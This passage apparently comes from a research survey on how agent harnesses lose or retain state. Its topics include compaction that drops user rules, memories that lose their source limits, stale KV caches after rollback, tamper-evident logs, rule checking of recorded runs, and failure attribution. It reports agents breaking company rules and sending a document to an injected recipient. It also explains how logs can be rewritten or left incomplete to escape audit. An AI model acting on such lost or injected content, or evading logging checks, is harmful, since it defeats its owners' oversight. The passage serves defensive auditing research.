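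These records are partly artificial. Each chat record joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date by the last. Wang and colleagues therefore also took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues and the coding runs that resolved them, and no compactor kept more than 28.6 percent. Context length clearly matters, since the better compactors kept about 90 percent of constraints in the tool-use setting when contexts were only 10,000 tokens long.

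Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tests more directly whether agents break a rule because it is missing from the summary. The agent first receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It does other work, and then the user asks for something the rule forbids. With the full history in context, none of seven models broke a rule. After compaction replaced the history with a summary, they broke a rule in 30 percent of episodes. Chen then edited a summary for one of the models, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it and never did so when Chen put the rule back.

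Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule. Each figure is based on 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. The top row suggests that the agent matters too, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both had DeepSeek's summaries. Still, GLM looks safe only when it writes its own summaries. A company that tested GLM as an agent and later switched to a cheaper summariser would have to test it again.

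Compaction most threatens compliance with rules that only the company knows. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Nearly all of the refund agent's limits are arbitrary company policies.

One remedy is to preserve the rules separately from the summary. When Chen put the rule in the system message, which the harness preserved word for word, compaction had no effect on violations. Re-inserting the rule after each compaction also reduced violations to zero, using about 47 tokens. Both methods work only if somebody has identified the rule. Wang and colleagues automate that step with a small language model that reads only the user's messages, picks out any constraints and adds them to a separate list. The harness attaches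 the list to every summary.

The list kept between 90 and 95 percent of constraints. Wang and colleagues also asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint. It chose correctly about 54 percent of the time with the summary alone, barely better than guessing, and at least 93 percent of the time with the list attached. Because the method reads only the user's messages, it has less text to process and doesn't mistake text on a web page for a user's rule, but it misses rules that reach the agent in a policy document.

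### Masking old tool results

A harness can also shorten the context without summarising anything. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tried this with coding agents in *The Complexity Trap*. In these agents, tool output makes up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average turn. Their harness replaced each tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and left the user's request and the agent's reasoning and actions unchanged.

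On 500 software problems, masking worked about as well as summarising. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8 percent with masking, at 61 cents per problem, and 53.8 percent with summaries, at 64 cents. With neither, it solved 53.4 percent at $1.29. Two of the five model set-ups solved fewer problems with a shortened context. The drop was not statistically significant for Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning fell from 40.4 percent to 36.4 percent with masking and 31.4 percent with summaries.

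Shah and Kathrotia infer that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes constraint loss. The evidence doesn't support this very well. Lindenbauer and colleagues measured solved problems, not whether constraints survived. Wang and colleagues tested a compactor that keeps only the last five turns and rewrites nothing, and it lost nearly every constraint given at the start. The important factor is whether the harness removes the user's own words. Masking leaves them in place, so it should protect what the user said, but it would hide a rule that the agent had read in a file. Masking also only slows context growth, so a long enough run will need something else.

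### Rewriting: stored memories

A summary usually lasts for one session, while a memory may influence decisions for months. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a consolidator turns a conversation into short memories. A user might say that she lives in Seattle, or a third party might report it without her ever confirming it. Either conversation may leave the memory "The user lives in Seattle", but only her own statement entitles the agent to change her address. The claim may well be true, but the memory has lost the limits on its use. Zhan and colleagues call this *authority collapse*.

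The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in one the user states the claim and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the task. They ran the pairs on seven language models, each with the same seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of which were adapted from existing systems.

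Some memories gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one version of the instructions, saved none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so none could gain authority. Across all the combinations, the consolidators omitted 74.0 percent of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2 percent with their limits intact and kept 17.8 percent without them. About two-thirds of the claims that got into memory had therefore lost their limits. Instructions to preserve the source greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

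Zhan and colleagues then gave the memories directly to seven models and asked each to do the later task. The table gives averages over the models.

| What the model receives | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
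| The claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the memory contained only the claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not the source allowed it, which makes sense because they had no way to tell. The warning made them act less often in both cases. Describing the source in words helped surprisingly little, even though the description would have let a human auditor spot the error. A label stating what the memory could be used for helped much more.

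The last experiment tested a way to assign the labels in practice. A model identified the message that supported each memory, and code labelled the memory according to the sender: "authorised" for the user, "attested" for the assistant and "unendorsed" for a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the number of authorised tasks completed went from 139 to 140. This result comes from one pipeline with one acting model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1 percent of the unauthorised actions when the bare claims had correct labels. A system that needs certainty should have a guard check the label rather than rely on the model to respect it. Labels also can't restore claims that the consolidator left out, which is why so many authorised tasks still failed.

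A memory can become outdated even when it keeps a link to its source. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from, and let them look up two records before making a decision. One memory said that a discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A newer record withdrew that ban, and an agent that followed the memory's link would see the withdrawal.

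In Nakayashiki's main run, six recent Claude and GPT models checked the stored memory of the ban about 20 percent of the time. They followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 cases, but all 32 agents that looked up the record followed the new rule. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the memory's wording, the models checked it 67 percent of the time, so they scrutinized a memory less when it read as a settled prohibition.

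When the harness used one of the two lookups for the critical record, 145 of 150 decisions were right, compared with 34 when the agents chose what to look up. A real harness wouldn't know which record is critical, but in a related test, one added sentence worked about as well. It told the agent to prefer memories that state a limit on an action it is considering. When the agents had four lookups for six memories, they usually found the critical record without help.

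These experiments cover bans that no longer apply, where an agent that obeys the ban misses an opportunity. The refund agent's owner would worry more about the opposite case, in which the agent still has the memory "the manager has approved refunds up to $500" after the manager has withdrawn the approval. The added sentence might not help there, because the agent would be looking for prohibitions and that memory is a permission.

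When an agent ignores something its user told it, an auditor also needs to know whether the fact ever got into memory. An unrelated paper also called *MemAudit* (2026) tests this with simulated users whose preferences the researchers know. It follows each preference through the conversation and into the final memory store, then tries to recover it both by reading the whole store and by using the system's own search. If the preference is in the store but the search doesn't return it, retrieval is at fault. If it isn't in the store, either the user never revealed it or the agent failed to save it, and the conversation shows which.

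### A prohibition that disappears

Suppose on Monday the shop's manager gives the refund agent 60 complaints about cracked kettles. She writes, "Review these and suggest refunds, but don't pay anyone until I confirm." In one of the files, the manufacturer advises refunding customers in full without asking for the kettle back. The shop lets the agent pay small refunds without a supervisor, so no guard will stop a $40 payment.

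| When | What the agent's readable state contains | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | The manager's full instruction | Nothing |
| Monday afternoon, after compaction | "Resolving 60 kettle complaints. 41 reviewed, 19 left. Full refund recommended, no return needed." | The ban on paying, and whose recommendation it was |
| Monday night, after consolidation | "Cracked kettles: refund in full, no return needed." | That this was only a recommendation |
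| Thursday, in a new session | The memory above and a new complaint about a $40 kettle | Any reason to wait |

On Thursday the agent pays $40. If the manager meant her ban to cover cracked kettles in general, the payment breaks it, yet Thursday's trace looks orderly because the agent read a complaint, recalled a rule and followed it. To find the ban, an auditor would have to work back from the memory through the summary to Monday's original messages, which is possible only if the harness saved those messages and recorded the links between all three.

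Each remedy helps at one point in this chain. A separate list of constraints would have kept the ban through Monday's compaction, but the lists that Wang and colleagues tested cover a single session, so the ban would still have needed another way to reach Thursday's session. An "unendorsed" label would have marked the manufacturer's advice as not authorising a payment, but it couldn't have restored the ban, because the consolidator worked from a summary that no longer contained it. If the ban had reached long-term memory, the agent might have kept obeying it after the manager lifted it.

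For this ban, the shop could more simply have the harness store "kettle refunds: on hold" in a field that only the manager can change, and have the payment guard check it. This works because the ban concerns a specific tool call. An instruction such as "be patient with the older customers" has to stay in text because there is no specific call for the guard to block.

Nobody has measured how often a whole chain like this goes wrong. Shah and Kathrotia note that no benchmark yet combines these faults. Multiplying the separate failure rates wouldn't give a sensible estimate, since the studies used different models and tasks, and an error in a summary changes the input to the consolidator.

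### Incomplete restoration: the KV cache

Rollback should be the answer when the manager discovers the mistake, but it may restore the text and leave other state behind. The KV cache is the least visible example. When a transformer reads a token, each attention layer computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* for it. The layer's output at position *i* is a weighted sum of the values up to that point:

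output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ*≤*ᵢ* *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the server stores them and computes only the new ones. Suppose the harness now deletes a rejected turn from the transcript but continues with the same cache. The sum still includes the keys and values of the rejected turn, and the model is affected by it much as if the text were still there.

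*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests whether this changes what an agent does. During a tentative step, the agent reads material that names an unapproved recipient for a sensitive document. The application rejects the step and removes it from the transcript. The agent then has to deliver the document to the approved recipient. Zhang and Yang run this last step twice with the same new tokens. One run keeps the old cache and the other uses a cache built from the remaining transcript, so any difference between the runs must come from the cache.

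The experiment covered 63 cases, combining seven open models, three routes for the material to enter and three strengths of wording. With the old cache, the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 cases, although the request didn't contain that recipient's name. With the rebuilt cache, it never did. In all 63 cases, the old cache produced the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the prompt. Seven of the 25 failures followed wording that only mentioned a recipient, so the effect didn't depend on a command.

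As a further control, they replaced only the recipient's name in the rejected material with neutral words of the same length. All the failures disappeared, so the content of the cached text had caused them, not the extra length of the cache.

The 25 cases do not give a failure rate for agents in general. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, two failed in some, and three failed in none. The three that never failed still had the rejected material in their caches, which testing only their behaviour would not have revealed. The experiment also used a tool that would send the document to anyone. A guard that checked the recipient against the approved one would have blocked every wrong delivery.

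Rebuilding fixes the problem because the server recomputes every vector from the text the harness kept, which excludes the rejected turn. Two methods that need less computation worked as well. The server can cut the cache back to its length before the rejected step, or restore a copy that it saved at that point. Cutting is safe here because a token's vectors depend only on the tokens before it, so the vectors before the cut contain nothing from the rejected step. Deleting a passage from the middle wouldn't be enough, because the vectors after the passage would still contain some information from it, as *Models Take Notes at Prefill* found.

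Telling the model to distrust rejected content only reduced failures from 25 to 14 of 45 cases across the five models tested this way. Nothing in the cache marks a vector as rejected. The rollback feature of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, didn't help. It correctly restored the transcript, which is all it is meant to do, but the failures continued at the same rate until Zhang and Yang also restored the cache.

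Many servers don't have this problem. If a server looks up cached vectors by the exact text of each request, it can't reuse vectors for text that is no longer in the request. The risk arises when an application keeps one session's cache and continues adding to it. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers handle their internal caches, so they record those as unknown.

### Incomplete restoration: files, memories and payments

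An agent that runs programs leaves behind files and running processes as well as vectors. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) made agents crash once during tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that an agent solves by typing commands. When the harness restored only the conversation, 8 to 13 percent of tasks recovered correctly. Restoring files as well raised this to between 28 and 42 percent. The remaining tasks depended on things such as a running server or data in a program's memory, which the restored conversation described as present even though they were gone.

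A capable agent sometimes notices and repairs the damage. In a preliminary test on 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues compared a live model with a fixed replay of its original actions. With only the conversation restored, the live model solved 28 percent of the tasks and the replay solved 6 percent. With files restored too, the replay did better, solving 48 percent to the live model's 34 percent. They suggest that the live model noticed something missing and made changes that took it further off course.

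Saving everything after every step would fix this but can make a busy machine almost four times slower. Crab monitors the operating system to see what each step changed, and saves only as much as it needs to. Tool call names don't reliably show what changed, because a command that runs a script may alter a hundred files or none. More than 75 percent of steps changed nothing that a recovery would need. Crab recovered every task and added at most 1.9 percent to the running time.

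An agent's long-term memory needs its own saved versions. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the agent's whole memory at every write. After a rollback, the agent can read only the version it has returned to. This works much better than asking a model to disregard what it learned later. On questions about long conversations, three small models scored between 31 and 39 out of 100 after a real rollback, and below 3 when they were only told to act as if one had happened.

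Choosing the right version is harder. Users can ask in plain language, for example, to undo the update about a trip, but ChronoMem picked exactly the right version for 20.5 percent of such requests on one benchmark and 33.4 percent on another. The manager would do better to choose from a dated list. ChronoMem also removes the later versions when it rolls back, so an auditor who wants to see what the agent believed on Thursday has to use the separate log of writes.

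None of these systems can reverse a payment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that restoring even a checkpoint of an entire machine leaves outside services unchanged, and that some designs restore different parts of the state independently. A rollback can therefore undo the safeguard against paying twice by resetting the approval to "unused" after the customer has received the $40.

*ACRFence* (2026) deals with this by keeping a log of irreversible calls that a rollback doesn't change. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent asks to send the same $40 to the same customer, ACRFence returns the recorded answer and sends nothing. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. It also warns the agent before it reuses a consumed credential. A guard that relied on a unique payment number could make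 the first comparison without a model and would be easier to verify.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) addresses the layer beneath such guards. It specifies, in a form a computer can check, what a framework must guarantee when it saves, interrupts and resumes a workflow. Such a guarantee could cover the approval flag, which has to stay "used" after any restore. It can't resolve a payment call that timed out before the rollback. The log holds a request but no confirmation, so ACRFence can only replay the timeout, and the shop still has to ask the payment company whether the money went out.

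## Recorded runs: what logs and replays can establish

If the customer disputes the $40, the shop's main evidence is a log that its own software wrote. The customer could fairly ask whether that log was complete to begin with and whether anyone has altered it since.

### A chain of three records

A *hash function* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it. The table shows the log of the refund that timed out, with invented four-character fingerprints. (Real ones usually have 64 characters.)

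| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval granted, $40 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Payment requested, $40 | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | Timeout | b093 | 52fa |

Each record's fingerprint is computed from its content and the previous record's fingerprint. Suppose somebody at the shop wants to hide the payment request and changes record 2 to "payment refused". Its fingerprint becomes, say, e6d8, but record 3 still contains the old one, b093, so anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

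Hash functions are public, however, so the same person can repair the chain. They put e6d8 into record 3, which changes record 3's fingerprint from 52fa to 19c4. No later record stores the old fingerprint, so the altered log passes every check. If a thousand records followed, a short program could update them all. Deleting record 3 is even easier, because records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. Digital signatures prevent this only if the person lacks the signing key, and the shop has its own key.

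Both tricks fail if somebody outside the shop wrote down "52fa" when the log had three records. This witness doesn't need to see the records. Because 52fa depends on all three, it protects them, but not any records added later.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log for agents that automatically gives such values to an outside witness. Each event records the action the model proposed, the guards that checked it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent drew on, the code versions, and who delegated the task. The recorder omits the model's written reasoning by design, partly because its form varies between providers.

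After every 100 events, the recorder combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. With this structure, called a *Merkle tree*, an auditor can check one event using about seven other fingerprints, without reading the other 99 events. The recorder then links each batch to the one before:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *M*ₜ is the final value for batch *t*. The recorder publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, where the shop can't change it later. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A timestamping service would also work if the shop and the customer agreed in advance to trust it.

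In one test, researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten places. The hash chain alone caught every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion at the final event. The Merkle values caught those two as well, provided the attacker left the stored values alone. Neither layer caught a fork, in which the log's owner shows different but equally valid histories to different people. Comparing the forks with the published values exposed all ten. An attacker who takes over the machine could still rewrite any entries made since values were last published, and could write false entries from then on.

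The protection adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch.

### What never reached the log

A log can pass all these checks and still be missing half the run, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record and therefore no broken link. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

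A log can easily omit events by accident. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes a logging add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code sends one signal after a tool call succeeds and a different one after a call fails. The add-on's first release handled only the success signal, so it never recorded a failed command. A refund log made this way could lack the payment call that timed out, which is the entry the auditor most needs. A hash chain would not reveal the omission, because it only detects changes made to the log after entries are recorded.

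An auditor can look for missing or false log entries by comparing the log with the outside world. The test in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires every actual change to match a record of an approved and completed action, and every such record to match an actual change. The numbers must also agree. If the payment company lists two $40 refunds and the shop's log lists one, a refund went unrecorded. If the log lists a completed refund that the company never made, the entry is false.

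This test compares the state before a run with the state afterwards, so it can't detect actions that leave no difference between the two. For example, it would miss an agent reading a customer's private file, or making an unlogged edit and later reversing it.

### Checking old logs against rules

An accurate and complete log may also lack the fields that a rule needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) fed recorded runs to MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against temporal-logic rules. They didn't run any agents. Each of their five general rules requires prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

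On AgentDojo's recorded runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks. They also raised false alarms on 36 of the 123 runs without an attack, or 29.3 percent. In banking, the false alarm rate was 79.2 percent.

Kekatos and colleagues say that the logs, rather than the logic, limited what they could test. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule that a transfer needs approval flagged every transfer, as a list of risky words would have done. AgentDojo gives its user a single message at the start of each run, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. Two other collections of recorded runs contained very few approvals. None of the three recorded when events happened, so the researchers could not use them to test a rule such as "an approval expires after 24 hours". Using logs they wrote themselves, they showed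 that MonPoly accepts an action 12 hours after consent and rejects the same action 48 hours after it.

Recorded runs do contain approvals when users take part throughout. In τ-bench, simulated customers write about seven messages per run, and in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. Those runs contain no labelled attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

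More specific rules also helped. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule for transfers with one that requires the payee *p* to have appeared earlier in the account's records, where ◆ means "at some earlier point":

□∀*p* [transfer(*p*) ⇒ ◆known(*p*)]

The new rule cut false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of the 25 attack-free banking runs, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. That sample is small, but across 700 attack-free banking runs by many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

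The new rule accepted any text that looked like an account entry. When the researchers planted one line in that format, 94 percent of the runs that the rule had flagged passed as safe. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught the same number of attacks as before with no extra false alarms. The two versions give identical results on logs without planted lines, so a test on ordinary logs would not have revealed the weakness.

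Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before, the state after, and how far the source can be trusted. The shop could use the approval number and the states before and after to check last month's refunds against its pay-once rule. This wouldn't show what the agent would have done if a monitor had blocked it, because an agent in a recording can't react.

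### Finding the step that went wrong

A rule can flag a bad payment without identifying its cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for finding the causes of failures. It contains 184 annotated failures from multi-agent systems. The *decisive error* is the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

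This definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, which a log does not record, so human annotators had to judge it. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the task. They were initially unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and later settled these by discussion.

The first automatic methods gave a language model the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The highest accuracy was 14.2 percent for finding the exact step and 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent.

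Results have improved a lot since then. The method that Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe uses a language model to work out which steps relied on which earlier ones:

1. The model links steps that belong together, such as a tool request and its result, or a calculation and the value it uses.
2. It marks every step that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and what later steps did with the result.
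4. It compares the candidates and picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one example from the DeFA paper, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves the correct table at step 12. Another overlooks *Demon Slayer* when it compares the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong total. DeFA attributes the error to step 16, which matches the human label.

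DeFA found the exact step in 48.9 to 52.7 percent of the Who&When cases with three 2026 models. Newer models probably explain much of the progress, because the 2025 halving method now reaches 31.5 to 37.5 percent with the same three models. Simple prompting still does so badly that *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) investigates whether models contain the answer internally but fail to express it.

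An investigator who starts from the right step only half the time still has to check the result by hand. Better inference also can't help much if the log lacks the decisive step. For example, when a summary drops the manager's ban on payments, the error occurs in the harness, between two of the agent's actions, and a log of messages and tool calls may not record it.

### Recording each transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at every *audit point*, their term for a moment when state moves between stores or agents. The table lists what they want recorded for each of the eight transfers and how a checker could use it.

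| Transfer | What the harness records | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The source, fingerprint, and trust and sensitivity labels of each piece of content; the tool call that produced it; for screenshots, the image's fingerprint and the regions detected in it | Code carries the labels forward |
| Context assembly | Fingerprints of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories; which control enforces each rule; which memories the harness admitted | Code compares fingerprints and applies the admission policy |
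| Compaction | The identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; a link to the full transcript and its fingerprint | Code matches identifiers; a model judges whether constraints survived |
| Memory write | The source passages with their fingerprints and labels; the authority label; any verification result; who wrote the entry | Code checks the source; a model assigns the authority label |
| Consolidation | The source passages and their fingerprints; the authority label; whether the entry is still valid; which entries it replaces or revokes | Code follows the links; a model assigns the authority label |
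| Action | The tool and arguments; where the inputs came from, with their labels; the approval number, permission used and number of uses so far; the time; for screen-based agents, the element clicked | Code applies the policy |
| Rollback | Which copies of the environment, transcript and memory the harness restored; the matching cache and session on the server, or a note that the provider hides them; effects already committed | Code matches the identifiers |
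| Delegation | The task, its sources and labels; the permissions passed on; the result that came back, with its fingerprint and labels | Code checks that the second agent received no extra permissions |

All eight kinds of record share one format with six groups of fields. The first contains the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the previous record's fingerprint. The second identifies what acted, who was responsible and which approvals applied. The third describes the input, and the fourth describes the output. The fifth lists the checks, their results and the constraints in force. The sixth links actions and rollbacks to saved copies and server caches. The records mostly hold fingerprints and links, while the full text stays in a separate store with restricted access.

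For Thursday's refund, these records would let an auditor trace the payment back to the manager's message, and the compaction record would list her ban among the dropped constraints.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a working version on 240 runs. Half were normal, including some with summaries, clean rollbacks and approved actions that needed special permission. The other 120 contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each:

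- an outside instruction with a forged source
- a constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that lost the limits on its authority
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the old cache in place
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on tainted content

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with standard *spans*, the timed entries that common monitoring software keeps for each operation.

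| Record | Faults caught | Normal runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked by code alone | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Standard spans, much like the AgentDojo runs, contained no lasting record of approvals, which caused false alarms. Checks by code alone missed only constraints that a summary had lost through rewording while keeping the identifiers. The median write time was 12 to 22 microseconds for most kinds of record and 82 microseconds for compaction, not counting any checks by a model.

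It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to real faults, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults as well as the fields and the checks, and the faults closely match what the fields are meant to expose. For example, a rollback that leaves an old cache behind is easy to catch with a record that contains the cache's identifier. The overall percentages also depend on giving each kind of fault 20 runs. The tool log caught 20 faults in total, the same number as there were runs of each kind, so its score could have been much higher or lower with a different mix of faults.

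Research on finding faulty steps gives some idea of how misleading planted faults can be. Deng and colleagues also used Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers inserted the errors. When given the whole log and asked for the faulty step, three models found it in 68.3 to 71.7 percent of those cases. With the same method, the same models found it in only 14.7 to 17.9 percent of the original Who&When cases, where the errors had arisen on their own. The two collections differ in other ways, so planting may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason not to expect 98.3 percent from a deployed system.

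All six kinds of planted fault also involve transfers that the recorder monitors, so the test doesn't cover failures like that of the Claude Code add-on, where the recorder failed to record events. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 percent, or 250 false alarms in 10,000 refunds.

The results of a further experiment are more likely to generalise. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link each output to its inputs, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Removing the approval and cache fields lowered it to 65.0 percent, and removing the comparison of text before and after a rewrite lowered it to 83.3 percent. The exact figures depend on the planted faults, but the largest drop has a more general cause, which is that an auditor has to guess where a memory came from if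 nothing links it to the original message.

### State machines drawn from action logs

Investigators can also study many logs together. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a finite-state machine from recorded runs as follows:

1. Replace each message with a short label for the action, such as "look up order" or "pay".
2. Arrange the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until their actions differ.
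3. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same action.
4. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it's the only way out of a state.

The resulting machine has one state for each kind of action, plus a starting state. Across twelve public collections of runs, the machines had 7 to 43 states. They followed almost every step of runs that the researchers had held back, and on the eight main collections they rejected at least 99.9 percent of runs with shuffled steps.

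The machine helps predict the next action. Across five collections, it lowered the average uncertainty to 0.93 bits, from 2.44 bits when predicting only from how common each action is. But its state is just the last action, so it predicts as well as a table of how often each action follows each other action. Cho and colleagues confirmed that the two agree to within 0.0009 bits.

They also predicted which runs would fail, using features such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how unusual its transitions were. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the best result was 0.941, for τ²-bench's telephone company. The early-warning monitor was tested on a set of coding runs using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. After about a third of each run, it scored 0.904, slightly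 below the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run, since 84.3 percent of them failed. At about that point, the features scored 0.66 on the first scale.

The number of states in a diagram of this kind follows from the list of labels, so any process that used every label would produce the same number, whatever happened inside it. As in Kolen's examples, the observer's choice of categories determines how simple the machine looks, and a reader can easily mistake a neat diagram for the agent's own states.

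The machine can also lose state that matters. Suppose half the shop's agents check the order and then pay, while the other half pay and then check the order, so no agent pays twice. Merging by last action puts both order checks in one state. A payment follows that state in some runs, so the machine allows "pay, check order, pay". By the Myhill–Nerode criterion, the two order checks belong in different states because a payment is acceptable after only one of them.

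The same recorded action can also come from very different internal states. For example, the two beliefs about the payment service both led to a retry but would lead to different actions after another bad signal. The log doesn't show this difference until the actions diverge.

Cho and colleagues think the machine reflects the agent's surroundings more than its model. They built one machine from the customer-service runs of four language models, and it could follow all four. This proves little, because its transitions came from all four models, but machines built separately for each model also shared most of their transitions. This is probably because the models had the same tools and tasks. Whether its model stores a few discrete states or a continuum, an agent looks up an order before refunding it because the refund tool needs the order's details.

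### Playing a run back and running it again

An auditor can replay a run exactly without calling the model. In the notation from the start, the harness computes each new state as *s′ = h(s, c)*, where *h* is ordinary code. If the log contains the starting state, every completion *c* and every tool result, running the same version of the harness on them reproduces every later state. The auditor can then confirm, for example, that a guard refused the second payment. The tool results have to come from the log, because calling the payment tool again might send another $40.

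To learn whether the model would make the same choice again, the auditor has to rerun it on the saved prompt, because playback can't show this. The auditor can remove the variation caused by random sampling by saving the random seed or by setting the *temperature* to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token, but the output may still change between runs.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how its chips divide up long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the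 model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

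The researchers then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds with their better version, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method soon afterwards.

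Making output deterministic can slow generation more on a shared server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together in SGLang and made only one deterministic. The slower routines applied to the whole batch, so total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks before releasing them. If a token differs, the system resumes from the last one that matched. More than half of requests never needed this correction, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) also gets repeatable output by controlling how the server schedules requests, on the grounds that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary.

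To replay a run of an agent that samples its tokens, an auditor needs both the saved seed and repeatable arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls random sampling but not rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of the processors can also change a model's answers, especially when the model reasons at length before answering. The shop would have to record these details at the time of the refund, and the original run would have to be deterministic too.

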